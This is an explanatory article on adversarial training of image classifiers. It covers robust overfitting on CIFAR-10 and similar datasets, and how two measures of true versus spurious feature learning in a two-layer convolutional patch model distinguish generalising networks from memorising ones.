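# Measuring whether neural networks learn true or spurious features, and how adversarial training changes the balance

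## Features, noise and adversarial training

A neural network that classifies images is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match the labels on a fixed set of example images. The goal is to classify new images correctly, and how well the network does this depends on what it learned from the examples. It may have learned a pattern that defines the class, such as a cat's whiskers, or accidental details of single photographs, such as the exact arrangement of leaves behind one cat. Either is enough to label the training images correctly, but the accidental details don't help with new images.

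Researchers call the pattern that defines a class the true feature, or signal, and the accidental patterns noise, or spurious features. With real photographs, it is hard to find out which a network relies on, because nobody can write a feature such as whiskers as a formula over pixels. Theorists therefore use artificial data. They choose one direction in the input space to carry the label, fill the rest with random numbers, train a small network, and measure how closely its weights align with the label direction and with the noise.

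Much of the interest in such checks comes from adversarial training. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. Adversarial training means training the network on such examples. The method works up to a point, and *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2025) proposes two measures of feature learning to explain where it stops working.

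### Robust on old images, fragile on new ones

A classifier f outputs a single number, positive for one class and negative for the other, and the label y is +1 or −1. The clean error is the probability that the sign of f(X) differs from y for a new input X. The robust error is the probability that f gives the wrong sign to at least one input within distance δ of X, where δ is a fixed perturbation radius. Since X itself lies within that distance, the robust error is never smaller than the clean error. On the training set, each error is the fraction of examples that f gets wrong in the corresponding sense, and accuracy is one minus error.

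Distance is usually measured with one of two norms. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel value separately, and an ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. For small photographs the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range.

No one can try every input within the radius, so researchers run an attack and count how often it succeeds. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the real one. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within the radius, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the network's loss, clips any change that exceeds the radius, and repeats. AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, is stricter. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the difference in robust accuracy between their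 40-step PGD attack and AutoAttack at about one percentage point in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

The puzzle appears on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) adversarially trained a wide residual network, a common convolutional design, at radius 8/255 for 200 passes through the training set. At the end, it classified 86.6% of clean test images correctly, but only 48.6% of attacked test images. Accuracy can be much higher on attacked training images. In a similar experiment, Li and Li measured 99.57% on these for the widest of their CIFAR-10 networks and 64.19% for the narrowest, so network size matters considerably.

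In the run by Rice and colleagues, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at pass 100 through the training data. It then fell by about eight points, even as the robust loss on the training set kept decreasing. Clean test error improved slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%. Rice and colleagues called the decline in robust test accuracy "robust overfitting" and found it on every dataset they tried. The term now also covers the resulting gap between high robust accuracy on the training data and much lower robust accuracy on new data.

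| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Robust test accuracy at its peak | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figure for the end of training is noisy (a standard deviation of almost nine points), but the change is in the same direction on every dataset. Rice and colleagues found that the usual remedies for overfitting helped only a little. They tried penalizing large weights, blanking out random squares of the image, and blending pairs of images. By the end of training, none of these beat holding back 1,000 training images and stopping when robust accuracy on them was highest. Larger networks reached higher robust accuracy but still overfitted.

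Catastrophic overfitting is different from robust overfitting. It can happen when training uses a weak one-step attack. The network learns to resist that attack but no stronger one, and the failure shows up when a stronger attack is used on the training images. Robust overfitting occurs under the same attack used in training and shows up only on new images.

The gap between clean and robust accuracy has roughly halved since 2020, from 38 points to about 20. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed RobustBench, the standard catalogue of robust models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 in that review has 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. It uses *MeanSparse* (2024), an add-on for adversarially trained networks that blocks small variations around the average of each internal channel. The entries Bunzel covers stop at 2024, so a better model may exist. Wu, Song and colleagues, in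 *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, got similar results with a different architecture, at 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy. Small networks trained with fast methods have improved much less. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for a ResNet18, and describes that as a record for fast methods.

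Much of the progress came from more data. In a test by Wu and colleagues, a mid-sized model reached 56.85% robust accuracy when it trained on the original CIFAR-10 images alone, and 73.77% when nine in ten of its training images came from an image generator. This fits the idea that the problem is memorising particular images, since millions of images are harder to memorise. But it does not prove it, because more data also helps a network that memorises nothing.

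The gap is also unlikely to close completely. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to many training runs and predicted that accuracy would plateau near 90%. In a small study, they also showed attacked images to people and estimated human accuracy at about 90%. They explain this by arguing that roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer look like their original class. If so, the benchmark is flawed because it counts answers that don't match the original labels of those images as errors.

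### The patch model

Photographs are too complicated for a proof about what a network learns. Li and Li used a patch model instead, as several theoretical papers had done before them in similar form. An input X consists of P patches, and each patch is a vector of d numbers. A fair coin decides the label y. One patch then holds the signal

α · y · w*

where w* is a fixed vector of length 1, the same for every input, and α is a positive number that sets the strength. An input with label +1 therefore contains αw*, and an input with label −1 contains −αw*. Which of the P positions holds the signal can differ from input to input. Every other patch holds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each direction orthogonal to w*, and nothing at all along w*.

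Li and Li give the example of a photograph in which one patch shows a cat's whisker or a dog's nose and the remaining patches show uninformative background, which is generated independently of the label.

Li and Li's simulation illustrates why a network could use the background anyway. It sets d = 100, P = 2, α = 10 and σ = 1. A noise patch then has a typical length of σ√d = 10, the same as the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio α/(σ√d) is 1. The dot product of a noise patch with itself is about σ²d = 100, but the dot product of noise patches from two different training examples is typically only about σ²√d = 10 in size, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. A weight vector that points along the noise of one training example therefore responds strongly to that example and weakly to all the others. The network can use it to get that training example right, but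 it doesn't help with new examples.

This clarity requires a rather simplified model, with a single true feature that sits in a single patch and noise that never overlaps with it. Li and Li note that the model could allow several meaningful patches, but the analysis would be much messier. As a description of photographs, the more serious simplification is probably that backgrounds are unrelated to the label, whereas real photographs show cats on sofas more often than on ski slopes.

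### The network and its training

The network in this model has two layers and m neurons. Each neuron r has one weight vector w_r, of the same dimension as a patch, and applies it to every patch, so the network is convolutional. For patch X[j], the neuron computes the dot product z = ⟨w_r, X[j]⟩ and passes z through an activation function. Li and Li use max(z, 0)^q and prove their results for q = 3, so a negative product gives zero and a positive one gives its cube. The second layer adds up the results with fixed weights.

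Li and Li also tie the neurons together in pairs. A neuron with weight vector w_r, whose output counts as positive, has a twin with weight vector −w_r, whose output counts as negative. If z = 2, the neuron contributes 8 and the twin nothing. If z = −2, the neuron contributes nothing and the twin −8. Either way the pair yields z³, and the whole network comes down to

f(X) = Σ_r Σ_j ⟨w_r, X[j]⟩³

apart from a constant factor of ½, which cannot change the sign of the answer. The output is thus a sum of one contribution from the signal patch and others from the noise patches, and the two measures, U for the true feature and V for the spurious one, summarise how the weights line up with each. Li and Li avoid a linear network on purpose. Earlier work had shown that linear models can become robust on new data under adversarial training in certain settings, so a linear model would miss the very phenomenon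 they wanted to explain.

Training starts from small random weights and uses gradient descent to minimise the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(X))), averaged over the N training examples. The product y·f(X) is the margin, which is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. At a margin of 0 the loss is 0.69 and falls with a slope of ½. At a margin of 5 both the loss and its slope are down to about 0.007. Each step of gradient descent moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. An example with a large margin therefore has almost no effect on the next step, which depends mostly on the examples that the network still gets wrong or only just gets right.

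Adversarial training replaces each example by the worst version of it within the radius:

minimise over the weights: (1/N) Σ_i max over X̂_i within δ of X_i of log(1 + exp(−y_i·f(X̂_i)))

In practice, adversarial training alternates between two steps. An attack such as PGD searches for the altered inputs with the highest loss while the weights stay fixed, and gradient descent then updates the weights on those inputs. The attack has to run again after each update because the old altered inputs are no longer the worst ones for the new weights. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training iteration with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

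Li and Li make two changes to this recipe. Their loss is a weighted average, with weight λ on the attacked example and 1 − λ on the clean one, where the plain version would have λ = 1. Their training attack can alter only the signal patch, and only along w*. Against a network that uses the signal, an attacker with an ℓ2 radius δ smaller than α can therefore at most shrink the signal from α to α − δ, and the noise patches don't change. This restriction keeps the mathematics manageable, but it also rules out attacks on the background, which PGD can make on a real image.

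### Three meanings of "spurious"

Writers on this subject use "spurious" and "non-robust" to mean at least three different things, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

Li and Li use "noise" to mean details specific to a single training example, such as the leaves behind one cat in a photograph, or the grain of one exposure. The leaves go with the label "cat" only because that one photograph has that label, and they will not turn up again. The measure V uses this sense of noise. It records how far the weights line up with the noise patches of one given example.

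Unlike noise, a shortcut predicts the label across many images. Suppose that nine in ten cats in a training set lie on sofas and nine in ten dogs stand on grass. Sofa fabric then predicts "cat" in both the training images and new images from the same source, so ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem. A network that relies on the fabric fails on images of cats on grass. The patch model as it stands has no shortcuts, because its noise patches are independent of the label and of one another. Studying shortcuts requires adding a second shared direction to the data.

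Some features are real but fragile, and these are usually called non-robust features. For example, a faint texture might run through photographs of cats in general, including new ones, but change each pixel by less than 8/255. A network that relies on this texture will do well on clean test images, but an attacker can erase or reverse it while staying within the permitted radius. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, lists reliance on non-robust features among the explanations that researchers have proposed for adversarial examples.

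A feature can be both true and non-robust, as in the patch model. For their main theorem, Li and Li set δ just below α, so the attacker can remove nearly all of the signal but never reverse it. Their true feature defines the class perfectly and is about as fragile as a feature can be without being reversed. A large U shows that a network has learned w*, but it does not measure whether w* can withstand an attack, because the formulas for U and V do not contain δ.

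## How the two measures are defined

U and V follow the split of the network's output into a part from the signal patch and a part from the noise patches. Li and Li define the true-feature measure as

U = Σ_r ⟨w_r, w*⟩^q

and the spurious-feature measure for training example i, with label y_i, as

V_i = Σ_r Σ_j ⟨w_r, y_i · X_i[j]⟩^q

Here r runs over the m neurons, and j runs over the noise patches of example i. The dot product ⟨w_r, w*⟩ is neuron r's alignment with the true feature. U is the sum of these alignments, each raised to the power q. A network has one U, because w* is the same for every input, and one V_i for each training example. In their simulation, Li and Li tracked the smallest, largest and average V_i.

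The label inside the brackets of V_i ensures that a positive V_i always means the noise patches move the output towards the example's own label. Suppose that an example has label −1 and that a neuron's dot product with the example's noise patch is −0.5. The neuron lowers the output, which is right for this label, and multiplying −0.5 by −1 gives +0.5. In their appendix, Li and Li put the label outside the power instead. This makes no difference because they assume that q is odd, and an odd power keeps the label's sign, as in (−1)³ = −1. If q were even, the label inside the brackets would disappear, since (−1)² = 1, and V_i could never be negative.

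### The clean margin

For an unaltered example, writing the signal patch as αy·w* and separating it from the noise patches gives the margin

y·f(X) = y · Σ_r ⟨w_r, αy·w*⟩^q + y · Σ_r Σ_j ⟨w_r, X[j]⟩^q

In the first sum, α and y are plain numbers, so they can move out of the dot product and then out of the power:

⟨w_r, αy·w*⟩^q = α^q · y^q · ⟨w_r, w*⟩^q

Because q is odd, y^q equals y. Multiplied by the y in front of the sum, it gives y² = 1, and α^q·U remains. The second sum is V, with the label outside the power. The result is

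y·f(X) = α^q·U + V

This is exact, and it holds for any weights, trained or untrained. The network classifies the example correctly when α^q·U + V is positive.

The formula leaves out the constant factor of ½, as Li and Li do in their appendix. Computing losses from U and V requires the factor, because a margin of 1.728 gives a logistic loss of 0.16, while half that margin gives 0.35.

For example, take q = 3, α = 10 and a network with a single neuron whose alignment with w* is 0.12. Then U = 0.12³ = 0.001728, and the signal part of the margin is 10³ × 0.001728 = 1.728. Calculating the signal part directly gives the same result, because the neuron's dot product with the signal patch 10w* is 1.2, and 1.2³ = 1.728.

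Adding the noise changes each example's margin. Example A has label −1, and the neuron's dot product with its noise patch is −0.5, so V_A = 0.5³ = 0.125 and the margin is 1.853. Example B has label +1 and a dot product of −1.3, so V_B = −2.197 and the margin is −0.469. The network classifies A correctly and B incorrectly, although U and the signal part are the same for both.

### Why U needs the factor α^q

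Li and Li use the measures to distinguish two kinds of network. One has learned the true feature and ignores the noise (U = Ω(1) ≫ |V|). The other has memorised noise without learning the true feature (U = o(1) and V = Ω(1)). As the patch dimension d grows, a quantity that is Ω(1) stays above some fixed positive number, and one that is o(1) shrinks to zero.

This sorting doesn't fit the paper's main theorem. In the theorem, after long adversarial training, U is of order α^(−q) and every V_i is of constant order. The signal strength α grows with d. If α = √d, for example, α^(−3) falls from a thousandth at d = 100 to a millionth at d = 10,000. So U shrinks to zero while V_i does not, and by the sorting rule this network has not learned the true feature. In the theorem, however, this network has partially learned the true feature, and its clean test error shrinks to zero. A network that ignored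 w* could not achieve that error, because the noise in a new example carries no information about the label.

Multiplying U by α^q removes the contradiction, because the signal part of the margin, α^q·U, is of constant order, like V_i. Li and Li use this product in their proof of the clean test error, so the problem is in the informal sorting, not the theorem. But a reader who plots U and V_i on the same axis could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the heights of the curves, since at α = 10, a U of 0.001 contributes as much to the margin as a V_i of 1.

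The mismatch arises because U uses a vector of length 1, whereas V_i uses the noise patches at their full length, about σ√d. V_i therefore includes the size of the noise, but U doesn't include the size of the signal, α. Suppose someone stores pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and divides all the weights by 255 to compensate. The network's outputs and every V_i stay the same, but U falls by a factor of 255³, about 16.6 million. The product α^q·U doesn't change, because α has grown by a factor of 255.

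Requiring U itself to be of constant size is also far too strict. At α = 10, U = 1 would make the signal part 1,000. The slope of the logistic loss is already about two billionths at a margin of 20, so gradient descent would practically stop long before U reached 1. A network can fit its training data very well through the signal alone with U near 0.005, which gives a margin of 5.

The factor α^q applies to clean inputs. Against an attacker who shrinks the signal to α − δ, it becomes (α − δ)^q.

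### Hard cases

Some simple sets of weights show what U captures and what it misses.

Two neurons with alignments +1 and −1 give U = 1 − 1 = 0. This correctly describes the output, since the two responses to the signal patch cancel and the network can't use the signal, but it doesn't show that both neurons are strongly aligned with w*. Small changes in the weights can also upset the cancellation. In Li and Li's model with q = 3, a gradient step raises every neuron's alignment with w* in proportion to the alignment squared, whatever its sign. If one step takes the two neurons to 1.01 and −0.99, U becomes 0.06, and at α = 10 the signal part rises from 0 to 60. Training from small random weights should not produce such a pair, since these steps only move negative alignments towards zero. The case matters more for networks built or edited by hand.

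V_i can also cancel, and in more ways. With three patches per input, one noise patch might contribute +8 and the other −8, so that V_i = 0 although the network responds strongly to both. Values of V_i can also cancel when averaged over examples. If one example has V_i = 3 and another has V_i = −3, the average is 0, but with a signal part of 1.728 the network misclassifies the second. The smallest V_i is therefore worth checking as well as the average.

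U also depends on how the network spreads its alignment over neurons. One neuron with alignment 1 gives U = 1, whereas a hundred neurons with alignment 0.1 give U = 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Both networks have the same total squared weight on w*, because their squared alignments add up to 1, but the second gets only a tenth as much output from it. U describes the output correctly, but it doesn't measure how many neurons have learned the feature or how much weight has moved towards it.

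For the same reason, a plot of U over time exaggerates how suddenly a network learns. If a single neuron's alignment grows twelvefold, from 0.01 to 0.12, U grows by a factor of 1,728. On a linear axis, U would look like zero for most of that time and then rise sharply. Plotting the cube root of U, or the alignments themselves, avoids this.

The last difficulty is that both measures are non-zero even before training, because the random initial weights are never exactly orthogonal to w* or to the noise patches. In their simulation, Li and Li use ten neurons and draw every initial weight from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ₀ = 0.01, so each neuron's initial alignment with w* is typically about 0.01 in size. Adding the cubes of the ten alignments gives a U of about 0.000012, positive or negative, and a signal part of about 0.012. The noise patches in this simulation have the same typical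 length as the signal, so V_i is also about 0.012 in size before training. The initial signal part and V_i are both negligible next to the margins of a trained network.

Both measures can be large before training if the initial weights are larger. With σ₀ = 0.1 instead of 0.01, every alignment is ten times larger and its cube is a thousand times larger, so α³·U and V_i would both be about 12 in size before the first training step. A V_i of 12 would then be no evidence of memorisation. Computing both measures on the untrained network, preferably for several random draws, gives a baseline range, and only what clearly exceeds that range should be treated as learned.

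The table compares these cases for q = 3 and α = 10. Its last column gives the largest alignment of any single neuron, a simpler measure that Li and Li use in their proofs.

| Alignments with w* | U | Signal part of the margin | Largest alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron at 0.12 | 0.001728 | 1.728 | 0.12 |
| One at +1 and one at −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One at 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| A hundred at 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 |
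| Ten untrained neurons, σ₀ = 0.01 | about ±0.000012 | about ±0.012 | about 0.015 |

### The largest single-neuron alignment

For proofs about training, a sum over all neurons is awkward, because each neuron changes at its own speed. Li and Li therefore follow the leading neuron:

u = max_r ⟨w_r, w*⟩

v_ij = max_r ⟨w_r, y_i · X_i[j]⟩

The first measure is the largest alignment with the true feature, and the second is the largest alignment with noise patch j of example i, again signed by the label.

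The maximum works as a stand-in because the neurons' alignments with w* grow so unevenly. For q = 3, each step raises a neuron's alignment by a multiple of its current square, and the multiplier is the same for all neurons at any given step. If the steps are small and two neurons start at 0.02 and 0.01, the second will have reached only about 0.017 when the first reaches 0.12. The ratio between them has grown from 2 to 7, and the ratio between their cubes from 8 to 343. A small difference at random initialisation can therefore lead to a single neuron contributing nearly all of U. Neurons that start with almost equal alignments can continue to make similar contributions for longer.

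If no neuron has a negative alignment, U lies between u^q and m·u^q, so the maximum determines U only up to a factor of m. That is good enough for many arguments about orders of magnitude, but the maximum is less useful for describing a finished network. It can't be put into the margin formula, and it gives 1 for the pair at +1 and −1, whose signal part is zero. Its starting value is also biased upwards, since the largest of ten random numbers centred on zero is usually positive. Like U, it needs a factor of α for comparison with its noise counterpart, because a neuron responds to the signal patch of a positive example with α·u, while v_ij already includes the length of the noise patch.

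### What training added to the weights

Another approach is to measure what training has added to each weight vector. Cao, Chen and colleagues developed it in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) to study when a network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data. Their data follow the patch model with two patches per input. They write μ for the signal vector, including its magnitude (αw* in Li and Li's notation), and ξ_i for the noise patch of example i. Their neurons are not tied in pairs. Half count positively in the output (s = +1) and half negatively (s = −1).

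The idea rests on a property of gradient descent. In this model, every update to a weight vector is a combination of μ and the noise patches of the training examples, because the gradient contains no other vectors. After t steps, a weight vector must therefore have the form

w_r(t) = w_r(0) + s·γ_r·μ/‖μ‖² + Σ_i ρ_{r,i}·ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖²

The coefficient γ_r measures how much signal the neuron has learned, and ρ_{r,i} measures how much it has memorised of the noise of example i. The coefficients are unique because the vectors on the right are linearly independent in high dimensions. Cao and colleagues call this expansion the signal-noise decomposition.

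All the coefficients start at zero, so the random initial weights no longer need a separate baseline. The coefficient ρ_{r,i} is a running total of what example i's noise patch has added to the weights. Only that example contributes to it, by an amount that depends on how poorly the network currently fits the example and how strongly the neuron responds to the noise patch. Cao and colleagues show that γ_r never decreases, and that ρ_{r,i} never decreases if the example's label matches the neuron's sign s and never increases if it doesn't. Dot products with the noise patches can both rise and fall, which makes them harder to use in a proof.

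Dividing by the squared lengths puts the coefficients on the same scale as the dot products. Since μ is orthogonal to the noise, taking the dot product of the decomposition with μ leaves

⟨w_r(t) − w_r(0), μ⟩ = s·γ_r

exactly. Suppose that a positive neuron's alignment with w* rises from 0.01 to 0.12, with α = 10. Its dot product with μ rises from 0.1 to 1.2, so γ_r = 1.1. The signal strength is already inside γ_r, so the problem with U doesn't arise here. When Cao and colleagues describe a network as having learned the signal if its largest γ_r is of constant size, the criterion means what it appears to mean.

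The coefficients also connect directly to U. In Li and Li's tied network, where s = +1 for every w_r,

α^q·U = Σ_r (α·⟨w_r(0), w*⟩ + γ_r)^q

The first term in the brackets is the neuron's initial response to the signal, and γ_r is what training has added.

### Nearly orthogonal noise

The corresponding statement for noise is only approximate, because the noise patches of different examples overlap slightly. Taking the dot product of the decomposition with ξ_i gives

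⟨w_r(t) − w_r(0), ξ_i⟩ = ρ_{r,i} + Σ_{k≠i} ρ_{r,k}·⟨ξ_k, ξ_i⟩/‖ξ_k‖²

The sum on the right is the contribution from the other examples. At d = 100 and σ = 1, ‖ξ_k‖² is about 100 and ⟨ξ_k, ξ_i⟩ typically has a magnitude of about 10, so each of their coefficients contributes about a tenth of its magnitude to the dot product.

Suppose training has given a neuron ρ = 1 for example 1 and ρ = 0 for example 2, and ⟨ξ_1, ξ_2⟩ = 10. The dot product of its weights with ξ_1 has risen by 1 and with ξ_2 by 0.1, even though the noise of example 2 has contributed nothing to the weights. A V_i computed from these dot products includes this leakage, which the coefficients exclude.

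Leakage can even make the dot product fall while the coefficient rises. Suppose ⟨ξ_1, ξ_2⟩ is −10 instead, and over some period the coefficient of example 1 rises by 0.05 and that of example 2 rises by 1. The dot product with ξ_1 then changes by 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05. The neuron has memorised a little more of example 1, but its response to that example's noise has fallen.

The leakage adds up over many examples. If a neuron has coefficients of size 1, with mixed signs, for 19 other examples, the total leakage at d = 100 is typically about 0.4, and it could reach 1.9 if all the terms had the same sign. Li and Li's simulation is this size, with 20 examples, so its coefficients and dot products could differ noticeably. The proofs avoid this problem by assuming that d is very large. In the worst case, the leakage grows like n/√d, where n is the number of examples, so d has to be much larger than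 n². Cao and colleagues assume an even larger d for other steps in their proof. For q = 3, they require d to be at least of order m⁴n⁴, up to logarithmic factors. With 10 neurons and 20 examples, and ignoring constants, that is 1.6 billion dimensions, which is far from networks that anyone would train. The condition is sufficient for the proof but probably not necessary for the behaviour.

An experimenter who has kept the initial weights can find the coefficients exactly, without relying on near-orthogonality, because the equations that relate them to the dot products are linear. In the example with ρ_1 = 1 and ρ_2 = 0, the measured changes are 1 and 0.1, and the equations ρ_1 + 0.1ρ_2 = 1 and 0.1ρ_1 + ρ_2 = 0.1 have only that solution. This method requires plain gradient descent or something close to it. Adam, a popular optimiser, rescales each coordinate of an update separately, so its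 updates are generally not combinations of μ and the noise patches, and the decomposition no longer covers everything that training has added.

Unlike the coefficients, U and V_i can be computed from the current weights, regardless of how the network was trained, and they add up to the margin. This makes them suited to explaining why a network gives a certain output on a training example, including the effect of leakage. The coefficients are better for identifying which example's noise the weights have absorbed.

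### Overlapping noise and wrong labels

The coefficients can also be used in settings where the formulas for U and V_i need changes. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same decomposition for the ordinary ReLU activation, max(z, 0), which is much more common in practice than its cube. It leaves the neurons untied, as Cao and colleagues do. Li and Li's tying of neurons would not work here, because max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z, so a tied ReLU network would be linear.

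They also let noise patches have a component along the signal μ. The formula for γ_r is then no longer exact, because memorised noise contributes to the dot product with μ. With α = 10, σ = 1 and d = 100, each unit of ρ_{r,i} typically changes that dot product by about 0.1. In Li and Li's model, the margin formula for U and V would still hold after this change, because the signal patch would still contain only signal. But the meaning of V would be less clear, because a neuron that had learned only w* would also respond slightly to noise patches.

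Wrong labels make a bigger difference. Kou and colleagues flip each label with a small probability p, so that some inputs contain the signal of one class and carry the label of the other. In Li and Li's network, the margin of such an example, measured against its wrong label, would be

y·f(X) = −α^q·U + V

The signal now counts against the training label, so with the single neuron at 0.12, the network can fit a mislabelled example only if V exceeds 1.728. However well the network has learned the true feature, it can fit the whole training set only by memorising noise. Mislabelled examples also pull γ_r down, so it is no longer guaranteed to grow steadily. Kou and colleagues prove that the losses of all the training examples fall at roughly the same rate, so γ_r still grows because most examples are correctly labelled. They also show that when the signal is strong enough relative to the noise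 and the number of examples, the network fits the wrong labels too but still has a test error close to p, the lowest that any classifier could achieve.

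## Telling a generalising network from a memorising one

A network can classify all its training examples correctly through the signal, through their noise, or through both, because the clean margin α^q·U + V_i only has to be positive. A new example contains the same signal patch αy·w* but different noise. Its margin is

α^q·U + V_new

where V_new is the same sum as V_i, taken over the new example's noise patches. The signal part is the same for old and new examples. Whether the network works on new data depends on how V_new compares with it.

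### What memorised noise is worth on new data

Take a training example with label +1 and a single noise patch ξ, and suppose that one neuron has the weight vector

w = ξ/‖ξ‖²

Its dot product with ξ is ‖ξ‖²/‖ξ‖² = 1, so for q = 3 it adds 1³ = 1 to V_i. The noise patch of a new example is independent of ξ. Its dot product with w is a Gaussian random number with mean zero and standard deviation

σ·‖w‖ = σ/‖ξ‖ ≈ σ/(σ√d) = 1/√d

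At d = 100 this ratio is 0.1 and its cube is 0.001, so the neuron contributes about a thousand times less on a new example than on the one it memorised. The noise scale σ cancels, so the ratio doesn't depend on how strong the noise is, but it shrinks as the dimension grows. At d = 10,000 it is about 0.01, and its cube is one millionth.

The response to fresh noise also has a random sign, so it is as likely to push the output towards the wrong label as towards the right one. A network that has only memorised noise therefore gets half of all new examples right, however small V_new is. A small V_new helps only if the output also has a signal part that the noise could disturb.

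Memorising a whole training set makes V_new somewhat larger. With 20 examples at d = 100 and one neuron per example, V_new is the sum of 20 small cubes with mixed signs, and this sum is typically about 0.02 in size. If a single neuron stores all 20 noise patches, its response to fresh noise is about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45, which gives a V_new of about 0.09 when cubed. Both values are small compared with a V_i of about 1. Li and Li make the same point for high dimensions, where V shrinks to zero on unseen data with high probability.

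V_new is positive as often as negative, so it averages zero over new examples. The average margin is therefore larger on training data than on new data by exactly the average V_i, which is the part of the training margin that does not generalise.

### The four combinations

The signal part and the noise part can each be large (enough to give a margin of about 1 or more) or small.

| α^q·U | V_i | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new clean examples | Typical case |
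|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Near zero | High | High | Signal learning |
| Near zero | Large | High | About 50% | Memorisation, random labels |
| Large | Large | High | High, if α^q·U exceeds the usual size of V_new | Benign overfitting |
| Near zero | Near zero | About 50% | About 50% | Untrained network |

U and V_i together distinguish all four rows. Training accuracy can't distinguish the first three from one another, and test accuracy can't distinguish the first from the third.

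The last row needs a qualification, because accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin. Early in training, a network might have a signal part of 0.05 and noise parts of about 0.001. Its loss is 0.67, barely better than the 0.69 of random guessing, yet it classifies almost every example correctly. Comparing the two parts with each other, as well as with 1, helps identify such cases.

**Random labels.** Replacing every training label with a coin flip leaves the images unchanged, so the signal patch still carries the true label, but this matches the assigned label in only about half of the examples. Examples where the two labels match increase the neurons' alignment with w*, and the others decrease it. If a fraction p of the labels is wrong, the net effect on alignment at the start of training is 1 − 2p times its value with correct labels, which is 80% for p = 0.1 and zero for p = 0.5.

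In a real sample, the cancellation is imperfect. Among 20 coin-flip labels, the numbers of agreeing and disagreeing examples typically differ by four or five, which leaves a net push of about a fifth of the usual size. This push weakens as U grows, because the disagreeing examples get smaller margins and steeper losses, which strengthens their opposing push.

Nothing comparable limits the growth of the noise coefficients. In Kou and colleagues' update rule, the growth of an example's noise coefficient depends on its assigned label, and the true label appears only indirectly, through the loss. Every V_i can therefore keep growing until the network fits its example, which gives the second row of the table. Their theorem does not cover coin-flip labels, because it assumes that p is below a small constant, but Li and Li cite earlier work in which large networks fitted random data. A run with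 coin-flip labels is also a useful reference point, because its V_i show what memorisation looks like in a given network when there is nothing else to learn.

**Benign overfitting.** The network in the third row has memorised its training examples but still works on new ones. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) defines benign overfitting by three conditions. The network fits noisy training data perfectly, no network of its kind could get the error on new data close to zero, and the trained network still comes close to the lowest possible error. The second condition usually holds because some labels are wrong, and fitting those labels requires a large V_i.

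The term "benign overfitting" also has a looser use that can cause confusion here. Cao and colleagues apply it to data without wrong labels, where a network that uses only the signal makes no errors. In their benign case, the network's noise coefficients stay about as small as its initial responses to the noise patches, so in terms of U and V_i it belongs in the first row. The network has enough capacity to fit the noise but has hardly done so.

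### Why one alignment outgrows the other

Which row ordinary training reaches depends on how fast the two alignments grow. The calculation is simplest for a single neuron with q = 3 and one noise patch per example. Let A be the neuron's response to the signal patch of a positive example, α·⟨w, w*⟩, and let B be its response to the noise patch of training example i, again signed by the label. Let s be the steepness of the loss, which is ½ at a margin of zero and approaches zero as the margin grows. Leaving aside the overlap between noise patches and the constant factor of ½ in the network, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes them as follows:

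A rises by 3η · α² · s · A²

B rises by 3η · (σ²d/n) · s · B²

The squares come from the derivative of z³, which is 3z². The factors α² and σ²d are the squared lengths of the two patches. The noise term has an extra factor of 1/n because the loss is an average over n training examples. All n examples contain the signal and push A in the same direction, but only one contains this particular noise patch.

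The signal's growth rate is therefore n·α²/(σ²d) times that of the noise, or n·SNR², where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio α/(σ√d). The starting points differ too. With random initial weights of scale σ₀, A starts at about σ₀α and B at about σ₀σ√d, so their ratio is SNR. The starting point matters because growth in proportion to the square is very slow at first and then explosive. If x rises by c·x² per step and the steps are small, 1/x falls by about c per step. Reaching 1 from a small starting value x₀ therefore takes about 1/(c·x₀) steps. Dividing the time the noise needs by the time the signal needs gives

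n · SNR² · SNR = n · SNR³

The network learns the signal first if this number is well above 1, and memorises the noise first if it is well below 1. For other powers q > 2, the same argument gives n·SNR^q.

The table shows this calculation for d = 100, σ = 1, n = 20, σ₀ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001. Each step count is for one response in isolation and assumes that the slope of the loss stays at its initial value.

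| Signal strength α | SNR | n·SNR³ | Steps until the signal response reaches 1 | Steps until the noise response reaches 1 | Growth of the slower response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 60 | 1,200 | Noise, from 0.1 to at most 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 510 | 1,200 | Noise, from 0.1 to at most 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 2,400 | 1,200 | Signal, from 0.03 to at most 0.065 |
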